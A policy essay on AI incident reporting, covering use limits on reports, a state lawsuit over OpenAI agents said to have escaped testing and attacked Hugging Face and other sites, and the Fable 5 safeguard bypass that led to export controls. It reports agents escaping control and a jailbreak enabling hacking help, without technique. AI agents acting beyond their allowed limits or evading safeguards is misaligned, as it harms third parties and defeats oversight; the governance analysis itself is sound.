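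The suspicion matters for AI because a report explaining how someone defeated a model's safeguards can serve as instructions for doing it again. American recipients will face it too, because the US government keeps some software flaws secret for its own use. Foreign developers and customers would therefore have reason to doubt a clearinghouse that worked closely with intelligence agencies. Developers could reduce the danger by keeping the working details and giving officials only a description, though officials would find such a report harder to check.

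This kind of suspicion also hinders international reporting. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that fewer than 30% of 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They recommend coordinated reporting across borders. Each country would then have to trust the foreign office that received its reports and every body that office might share them with.

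### One recipient or several

Sending a report to several offices makes it harder to suppress. Suppose each office has a 30% chance of suppressing a report that embarrasses a political ally. If the offices decide independently, the chance that all of them suppress it is 9% with two offices and 2.7% with three.

Each added office makes a report harder to bury, because all of them would have to bury it, but also raises the risk that at least one will misuse it. In the earlier example, a company stopped reporting once it saw more than about a 5.7% chance of partisan use. If it puts the chance at 4% for each office, it will report to one. With two offices the combined chance is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, and with three it is 11.5%, so the company stays silent in both cases.

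Neither calculation is exact, because offices do not act independently. A governor's appointee and an attorney general from the same party may want to protect the same company. Reports are harder to suppress when they go to two offices whose heads owe their jobs to rival parties, but the company can then be almost certain that one of the offices is unfriendly to it.

Several recipients also make inconsistent demands. From January 2027, a developer whose incident qualifies in all three states will have to meet different deadlines. Its account may change between the first and last filings as engineers learn more, and an opponent who obtained both could present the difference as a lie. One office might also ask the company to publish a detail that another wants kept secret.

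It is most important for a second government office to receive incident reports when a developer strongly prefers to report to only one. The developer may trust that office because it is fair or because the developer expects favours from it, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Letting developers choose a single recipient would therefore produce more reports but do little to stop favouritism.

As a compromise, a company could send the full report to one office and send a second office only a notice that the report exists. The notice would include the date and a digital fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the report file. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The second office, ideally one whose head owes the job to a different political party, could later ask what happened to the report and check that nobody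 had rewritten it. The notice would still reveal that something had gone wrong at a particular company, and that alone could be damaging in the week before an election. Companies could reduce that risk by sending a notice every month, whether or not they had anything to report.

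## Limits on what may be done with a report

A company that trusts the office receiving its report still has to worry about where the report goes next and who will run the office in a few years. A use limit, which restricts what officials may do with a report, can address both worries if it is in a statute. American cybersecurity law contains detailed use limits, which Congress wrote because hacked companies feared that reporting an attack to the government would bring regulators and lawsuits.

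### Telling customers, investors and the government

A hacked company in the United States may have to tell three groups about the same event. State breach notification laws require it to tell the people whose personal data the hackers obtained, so those people can watch their accounts or freeze their credit. California's law took effect in 2003, and Alabama became the last state to pass one in 2018.

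Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that data breach disclosure laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. They used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, comparing changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so. An earlier version of the study, with data only to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft. A letter about a breach may lead someone to discover and report a theft they would otherwise have missed, which would make the laws look less effective than they are.

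Breach letters are useful because recipients can act on them, but nobody outside a developer could do much with a letter about a model that disabled an internal monitor. If an AI agent copies employee records from another organisation, the duty to notify usually falls on the organisation that held the records, which must first find out that the agent was there.

In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose a cyber incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it was material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A company could delay if the US attorney general found that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, so a presidential appointee could allow one company a delay and refuse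 it to another. Criminals tried to exploit the rule before it took effect. In November 2023 a ransomware gang called AlphV said it had broken into MeridianLink, a lending software company, and then complained to the SEC that MeridianLink had not disclosed the attack.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) directs the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to make organisations in sectors such as energy and health report substantial incidents to the government within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

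Limits on use can protect only the report to the government. Anyone can read a filing to investors, and a letter to thousands of customers soon reaches reporters. A publicly traded developer might file a protected report with an agency and have to publish much of the same information a few days later.

### What two federal acts promise

CIRCIA's protections resemble those of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers companies that voluntarily share technical data about threats, such as the internet addresses an attacker used. Both acts exempt the information from the federal Freedom of Information Act and its state equivalents, so a rival or a campaign researcher can't get it through a public records request.

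Both acts also preserve legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers out of court. A company that shows privileged material to outsiders normally risks losing that right. The acts' protection matters because courts can read privilege narrowly. After a 2019 breach at Capital One exposed data about some 100 million Americans, a federal court ordered the bank to give the customers suing it a forensic report by the security firm Mandiant. The court reasoned that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

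Fear of such orders affects how companies investigate. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), and found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend fixes and restricted who inside the company could see the findings. An AI developer's lawyers could do the same after an incident, and its engineers would then learn less from it.

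The limits on enforcement have exceptions. The 2015 act bars federal, state and local governments from using shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities, though they can use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. CIRCIA bars them from regulating a company using information obtained "solely" through its report, so a regulator that learns the same facts elsewhere can still act on them. CIRCIA's ban also doesn't apply if the regulator lets companies meet its own reporting duty by filing with the cybersecurity agency.

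The 2015 act bars suits against a company merely for sharing threat data in the way the act allows. CIRCIA bars suits based solely on filing a report. It also keeps the report, along with drafts and other records created only to prepare it, out of court and regulatory proceedings. Neither act protects a company from a suit over the security failure that let the hackers in.

CIRCIA's protection also depends on reporting. If the agency thinks a company has failed to report, it can request information and then issue a subpoena. It may pass the answers to federal prosecutors or regulators, who may use them against the company. A company that reveals facts under subpoena would therefore not get the full protection it would have had if it had reported the same facts on time.

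### Protections that expire

The 2015 act's protections lapsed for six weeks after expiring on 30 September 2025. Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the committee responsible for the act, had blocked attempts to renew it unchanged. He wanted guarantees that the cybersecurity agency would not police speech, after conservatives had accused it of censorship over its work on election misinformation. Many businesses and members of both parties supported renewal, but a dispute over a different part of the agency's work stopped it.

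Congress revived the act through a temporary spending law in November 2025, and early in 2026 extended it to 30 September 2026. The act would therefore protect information a company shared in December 2026 only if Congress renewed it again. CIRCIA has no similar expiry date, but companies don't have to report under it until the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency missed the October 2025 deadline for that rule and set a new target of May 2026.

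Supporters of the 2015 act predicted that sharing would fall steeply during the lapse, but their predictions don't show that it did. A six-week gap during a government shutdown would be a poor test anyway, since many of the officials who handle such reports were on leave. Better evidence comes from a period when the protections were fully in force. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (2024) found in *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. A major contributor had stopped sharing because of security concerns, so legal protection was clearly not sufficient for sharing, though it may be necessary.

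AI legislators could copy the 2015 act's rule that information shared while the act is in force stays protected after it expires. Without such a rule, a company would have to predict how a future Congress will vote before it reports, and it might hold back a report in the last months before an expiry date, when the next government's intentions are least certain.

### Confidentiality in the AI laws

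AI laws do much more to keep reports confidential than to limit how officials use them. The table compares the two cybersecurity acts with California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's confidentiality rules, which are in Article 78.

| Protection | 2015 act | CIRCIA | SB 53 | EU Article 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
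| Legal privilege | Preserved | Preserved | No provision | No provision |
| Use by regulators | Barred for lawful activities, with an exception for new rules | Barred if the report is the only source, with exceptions | No bar | No bar |
| Private lawsuits | No suits over the sharing itself | No suits over the report, and no use of it as evidence | No provision | No provision |

SB 53 requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before they forward a report, but they may still forward it despite those risks. The exemption from records requests does not prevent the attorney general from using a report to build a case.

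New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 bring reports even closer to the attorneys general who enforce those laws. Both states' general records laws let agencies withhold trade secrets and some security details. These exemptions can help keep a report from a competitor who requests it, but they don't restrict what a hostile official who already has the report can do with it.

Article 78 covers the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the AI Act. They may request only data they strictly need, must protect it from hackers and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion protects companies against a change of government, as NASA's destruction of original reports does. But confidentiality under Article 78 is also partly meant to keep outsiders from disrupting investigations, so a developer can't rely on it to stop enforcement.

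### People whom the limits do not bind

A ban on regulatory use would not cover many of the officials whom AI developers fear. A procurement official who cancels a contract because of a report is choosing a supplier, which is not obviously regulation. CIRCIA also limits federal agencies to using reports for listed purposes, but one of these is a "cybersecurity purpose". An official could describe dropping a disfavoured supplier as protecting government systems. To prevent this, an AI law would have to explicitly restrict the use of reports in decisions about contracts, export controls and security designations.

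Legislators are even harder to restrain. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution or lawsuits over what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used a subcommittee hearing to read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. A member could do the same with an incident report. SB 53 also allows officials to send reports to California's Legislature, where some members of each party have reasons to quote them.

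People can also leak or steal reports. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered 23 experts' views on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. The experts warned that reports could leak and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. A useful report may include an agent's memory, messages and records of the tools it used, so a leak could expose customers' data as well as the company's mistakes. Courts can punish the leaker but can do little about the publicity, because the Supreme Court has protected journalists who publish truthful information of public concern even when their source obtained it illegally.

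Another gap is that an exemption from public records requests doesn't stop someone who is suing a developer from demanding the report through the court. Comair's pilots faced this problem when a court ordered the release of their safety reports. CIRCIA closes this gap by keeping reports out of evidence, but the AI laws do not.

A use limit in one state's law also can't bind another state. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, a Republican, subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. His office defined the intrusion partly by citing OpenAI's own blog post about it (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Marshall had earlier joined other states in a letter demanding transparency from the company (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Even a perfect use limit in California's law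 would have left him free to investigate. Congress could bind every state, as it did in CIRCIA, but states that already suspect Washington of trying to block their AI laws would probably see such a limit as another form of preemption.

Limits that prevent only some partisan use may still be worth having. In the earlier example, a company kept quiet because it saw a 10% chance of partisan use, but it would have reported if the chance had been below about 5.7%. A limit that prevented half of this use would lower the chance to 5%, so the company would report. Preventing only a third would lower it to 6.7%, which is still too high for the company to report.

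### California's action against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. His office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that he had served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out how it would investigate and disclose such events.

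On 16 November, 13 days after the midterm elections, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, a doctrine governments have long used against activities that endanger a community, such as pollution. The first page does not cite SB 53, and the state's emergency office had already said that the Hugging Face hack fell below that law's reporting threshold. A company can therefore face a state lawsuit over an incident it had no duty to report.

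The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts have discretion over how to count violations, and counting each misled customer separately could make the total enormous. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes the suit as apparently the first in which a US state has applied public nuisance law to AI agents' behaviour during internal testing.

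#### Where the figure of 80 came from

The state alleges in the complaint's introduction that OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made only some of these incidents public. Its log listed 28, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), or 27, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). If the log and the state count incidents in the same way, OpenAI had kept more than 50 private. Mills nevertheless describes the whole total, at least 80, as undisclosed.

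It is unclear whether OpenAI volunteered the figure or was compelled to give it. *OpenAI (NASDAQ: OAI) Concealed Over 80 Autonomous Agent Control Failures* (Scott, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that the company disclosed it privately to California investigators. The complaint's introduction does not say whether OpenAI was answering a subpoena. It does say that OpenAI had responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. None of these seems likely to have contained a total that OpenAI had not published. The company's lawyers may instead have given the number in a letter or a meeting.

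Even so, they would have been talking to an office that was investigating the company and could demand answers, so this is probably best described as disclosure under pressure. A law that protected only voluntary reports would need a rule for this common situation, in which a company answers an informal question because it expects a formal demand to follow.

#### The state's case and OpenAI's reply

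Bonta says he sued OpenAI for endangering the public and obstructing his investigation. The complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that its safeguards were robust while breaking its own policies, including the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

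On obstruction, the state says OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". By this account, OpenAI got into trouble for disclosing too little. The state had good reason to go to court, since it knew of 80 losses of control, some involving government bodies and schools, and could not find out what had happened in most of them.

OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI companies had found in their own systems. In the statement to CNBC quoted by Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company said that since the attack it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue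 to. On the day of the suit, it announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing.

The charge of selective treatment has some basis. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, and Mills notes that no state had brought a public nuisance claim against either company over them. But the lack of such suits also supports Bonta, because it shows that disclosure alone did not lead to one. The known facts also differ, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company for about two and a half days.

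A partisan explanation is also possible, since Bonta is a Democrat and OpenAI's president helped fund a network that opposes state AI laws. But two Republicans have also acted against OpenAI. Marshall began investigating the same incident before Bonta served his subpoena, and Smalley notes that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued the company in June for allegedly releasing a product it knew could harm consumers. Officials in both parties may want to be seen confronting a large AI company, so their motive could be political without being partisan.

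#### What other developers may learn

Other developers could reasonably conclude that concealment is dangerous. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could not have avoided scrutiny by staying silent. The state also counted OpenAI's incomplete answers against the company. Developers who read the complaint closely should be more willing to answer investigators fully.

Companies may also draw the less helpful lesson that they should publish less about what caused a failure. The introduction to a lawsuit against OpenAI cites the figure the company gave to Bonta's office as evidence that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", and the complaint calls the company's blog posts "self-serving". Scott reports that OpenAI had acknowledged failing to monitor its agents in ways that its own researchers considered necessary, and that this admission troubled investigators.

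The suit also gives developers another reason not to look for incidents. If another company had 80 similar incidents but its monitors caught only 16, it could truthfully tell investigators that it knew of 16. A company that expects the state to treat its published safety policy as a promise may also publish a weaker one. The suit may have these effects even if it is fully justified, because other companies respond to how OpenAI's information was used as well as to why the state sued.

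### Does protection shelter wrongdoing?

Critics can object that protecting reports would let careless companies escape responsibility by reporting an incident. The objection is stronger for AI than for ordinary cybersecurity. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that security reporting usually assumes the operator of the attacked system is the victim. Congress could offer hacked companies protection without seeming to excuse an attacker. In the Hugging Face incident, however, the reporting developer's own agents were the attackers, and the people they harmed might want to sue.

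The objection applies most directly to immunity. A use limit can leave every penalty in place and restrict only how officials prove their case. CIRCIA does this by protecting the report and the records created solely to prepare it, but not the underlying facts. Suppose a developer's logs show a model breaking into another company's systems, and the developer reports the break-in to the agency. A court could not admit the report as evidence, but the victim could still obtain the logs, question the engineers and win damages. The developer could not shield a log by attaching it to the report, because the log was created for another purpose.

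This solution works only if records of the incident still exist. The EU AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises a slow-moving compromise. A company could then have a protected report about an incident but no usable evidence of it. A law that protects reports should therefore require companies to preserve the relevant logs from the moment they discover an incident.

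A harder problem is that officials can use a report to find other evidence. If they read it and then demand the logs it describes, the protection does little for the company. Legislators could forbid officials to use any evidence they found through a report, but that can protect serious wrongdoers. In 1987 Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, this kind of immunity so that he would testify at televised hearings. An appeals court later set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial, and prosecutors dropped the case.

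A compromise would bar officials from opening a case solely because of a protected report. They could do so after a victim, an employee or another independent source had pointed to the same event, and could then gather evidence in the usual way. To prove that they had not just followed the report, officials could record the independent source before asking to see the report. This would be much easier to check if a custodian kept the report away from prosecutors.

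Legislators could also exclude reckless conduct and late reports from protection. These exclusions make sense because a company shouldn't be able to ignore a known danger and then gain protection by filing a report, or delay reporting to see whether a journalist finds out first. But in a hostile political climate, officials could call every company they dislike reckless. California already alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed its models without adequate safeguards. If such an allegation alone could remove protection, no developer could rely on being protected. Before a company loses protection for recklessness, a court should have to find that it was reckless, using evidence other than the report.

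Lateness is easier to judge if the deadline runs from a recorded event, such as an alert in the company's monitoring system. CIRCIA's subpoena rule offers a useful penalty for missing the deadline, because officials can use subpoenaed information that would have been protected if the company had reported it. A company that was a day late because the case was doubtful would need some leniency, or it might decide it had nothing left to gain by reporting.

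If such a law had existed in 2026, OpenAI could have reported all 80 or more incidents under protection, and Bonta could not have quoted the total from those reports. He could still have sued over the attack on Hugging Face, using the victim's published account, and demanded OpenAI's logs and testing policies. He could also have investigated any other incident that a victim or employee brought to him. Incidents known only from the reports would not have reached court. This would hurt any victims who never learned of an intrusion, so the law would also have to require OpenAI to tell them.

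## When a report reaches officials in conflict with the company

Rules protecting a company's own reports would not have helped Anthropic in June 2026, because the report that reached the government came from Amazon. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its researchers were testing Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for general use. They found a way round those safeguards that let Fable help with some hacking-related work it was supposed to refuse. Events then moved quickly (times are Eastern):

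- **Tuesday 9 June:** Anthropic released Fable to the public and Mythos to selected partners. It had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.
- **Thursday 11 June:** Amazon had already told Anthropic about the weakness. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every company's leading models worried him, as Herrera and Nolan report.
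- **Friday 12 June, morning:** By now at least five other companies had also called officials.
- **1 p.m.:** Officials told Anthropic to take both models down within 90 minutes, according to an Anthropic source.
- **5:21 p.m.:** Anthropic received an order from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models without government approval, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff.
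- **About 10 p.m.:** Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

### Conflicting accounts

The administration blamed Anthropic's response to the warning. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accuses the company of "recklessness". Several sources in the article say the government had made clear that Fable would be the first test of the president's June order on AI security. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking said it would not have imposed export controls if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

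Officials also worried about China. They suspected that a South Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos had Chinese ties. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a company's access when the government asked. Even before Fable came out, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls, according to the Washington Post account relayed by Herrera and Nolan.

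Anthropic replied that it had never refused to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the order did not explain the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later tested other models, and several weaker ones could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too.

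Many outside security experts took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report justified. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the order. They feared that companies would remove abilities that people defending computer systems rely on. Axios also reported that the administration had called one outside reviewer a "radical Democrat". That description was irrelevant to the technical question, since anyone with access to the other models could repeat the comparison.

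Some of these disputes would be easy to settle. Officials said Anthropic had told them that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Phone records would show when any calls took place.

The technical dispute is harder. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as threats because none had reached Mythos's level. Anthropic's comparison shows that Fable did nothing unusual in Amazon's tests, but not what a more persistent attacker might have got out of it. Anthropic's best answer is that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that broadly defeated them.

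### The terms of release

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes a letter from Lutnick, seen by Reuters, that set out what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
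- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report any malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The administration can fairly say its pressure produced a fix, but officials settled for less than the unbreakable safeguards they had reportedly wanted.

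The new reporting duty is badly designed for two parties that distrust each other. Taken literally, "any malicious activity" would cover every clumsy attempt at misuse by a customer, and Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic describes a narrower commitment, which is to notify officials of "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns" and take part in the planned federal clearinghouse. Under Lutnick's terms, the company takes a risk whether or not it reports an attack, because failing to report could count as a broken commitment and reporting could count as a change of circumstances. The terms also bind only Anthropic, so the government could end up with a long record of attacks on Anthropic's models and a short one for its rivals.

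### The fight with the Pentagon

The two sides already distrusted each other because of a more openly political dispute. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and threatened that if it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk or use an emergency production law to force it to supply its models without the restrictions.

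Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations, and that a supplier with strong objections might build them into its next model.

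Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond beforehand. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

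On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law in this case is broader than the one in the California case, which concerned sabotage by an "adversary". It covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever their intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of its terms.

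Neither case is over. The government said it would appeal Lin's August ruling (The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, insisted that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" despite a ruling against the government (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). He could say this because Lin's rulings did not cover the second designation.

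### What a company has to prove

The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people or companies for protected speech. To win a retaliation case of this kind, a company has to prove three things:

1. It engaged in protected speech.
2. The official action would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak.
3. The speech was a substantial motivating factor in the action.

The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it could have.

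Lin had unusually direct evidence on the third point. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic had become riskier partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon's conduct was also inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

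The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. After an incident, a developer may likewise be free to criticise an order to withdraw a model but have no free speech right to refuse it. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) points out that Lin did not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech.

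The test works better for a company punished over a newspaper interview than for one punished after an incident report. A report describes a real failure, so officials can say they would have acted on it no matter who told them. Courts face a similar problem when someone claims the police arrested them for their opinions. In *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019), the Supreme Court held that such a claim generally fails if the police had good grounds for the arrest, unless the person can show that others who did the same thing were not arrested. A developer would likewise need to know how officials had treated its rivals' failures, which are often confidential.

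The test also favours officials who don't state their reasons. Lin could examine the posts and memo from February and March, but the June order included no explanation. A hostile official who has read her ruling has good reason to put less in writing next time.

### Why a court's help comes late

Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the final ruling took another five months. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days from filing to judgment. If Anthropic had sued over the export controls on the evening they arrived and won an order in 17 days, the order would have come on 29 June, one day before the government lifted the controls.

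Much of the damage from a designation happens before a court can strike it down, and a ruling can't make lost customers return. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the Pentagon's measures, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other AI suppliers, according to MeriTalk.

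Judges may also decline to intervene early. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military decisions during a conflict.

Export controls are even harder to challenge. The June order probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Congress exempted decisions under that act from the general law that lets companies challenge arbitrary agency decisions, so a company can mainly bring constitutional claims or argue that the act doesn't cover the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy group LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers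 for publicly available AI systems.

### The action against Chris Krebs

Cybersecurity companies had already seen a president act against an employer over one employee's past statements. Chris Krebs was the first director of the federal cybersecurity agency. Trump fired him in November 2020 after Krebs vouched for the security of that month's election, which Trump claimed had been stolen.

In a memorandum signed on 9 April 2025, Trump accused Krebs of abusing his office to censor conservative views, revoked his security clearance and ordered a review of his government work. He also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs then worked, which had played no part in the 2020 dispute. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later. When Reuters asked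 more than 30 cybersecurity companies and industry groups about the memorandum, only one commented.

An incident report often depends on the judgement of a few well-known specialists, some of whom have worked in government. After the memorandum, a developer has a reason not to hire people who have contradicted a president, or to keep their names off its reports. Courts might not help, because judges have long been reluctant to second-guess decisions about security clearances.

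### What the record shows about motive

The evidence of political motive is strongest where officials wrote down their reasons. In the Krebs memorandum, they openly complained about what Krebs did and said in office. In the February posts, officials attacked Anthropic's politics, though two courts considering much the same events disagreed about whether speech or the contract had caused the designation.

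Several facts about June suggest that the security concern was sincere. The warning came from a major investor that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. The National Security Agency had wanted controls before Fable's release. The order also covered Mythos, whose partners already had a version with fewer safeguards and did not need a bypass. Worry about foreign access explains the inclusion of Mythos better than the bypass does, although The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions that the reported link to China rests on anonymous sources. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company affected.

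Other facts suggest hostility. Officials set a 90-minute deadline and gave no written reasons, and the administration attacked a reviewer's politics. OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. Officials would answer that they had asked Anthropic first and it had refused.

Nobody can tell from this record what the administration would have done if a company it liked had released the same model with the same weakness. The officials themselves said no other company had a model that capable. Lin's findings about the Pentagon in February don't settle the question, because different departments led the action in June. Most of the detailed accounts also come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute. The officials may have been both worried about the model and glad to discipline the company.

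### Rules that would have helped

Since an official's motive is hard to prove, it makes more sense to require procedures that limit what a hostile official can do and help an honest one show good faith. The gaps in the June record suggest what those procedures should be.

Officials should have to give written reasons when they restrict a model. Just Security argues that the Commerce Department could have ended speculation about its motives by publishing what the threat was, how to remove it, and whether other models might have similar weaknesses. A public version could leave out the technique, and the company could receive a fuller one. Written reasons also make it harder for officials to change their justification later. In the Pentagon case, Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the government later dropped that claim and relied instead on the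 risk of tampering with future versions.

The company also needs a short time to reply. Lin found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works and that Anthropic could easily have corrected it. In June, even 24 hours would have allowed Anthropic to test rival models. Officials can allow a reply even when some of the evidence is classified. In a 2014 case about a Chinese-owned company that had bought wind farms near a Navy site, the D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and answer it.

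Before imposing a lasting restriction, officials should have a technical body run the same test on comparable models from other companies. If those models fail too, the government should ask every company whose model failed for a fix, or explain why one model is more dangerous. The comparison would give an unfairly treated company valuable evidence for a retaliation claim, and it would also show when a company's model really was worse. But the standard could slip, because each company could excuse a dangerous weakness by pointing to a competitor that already had it. Officials should therefore set some limits that apply no matter how many models exceed them.

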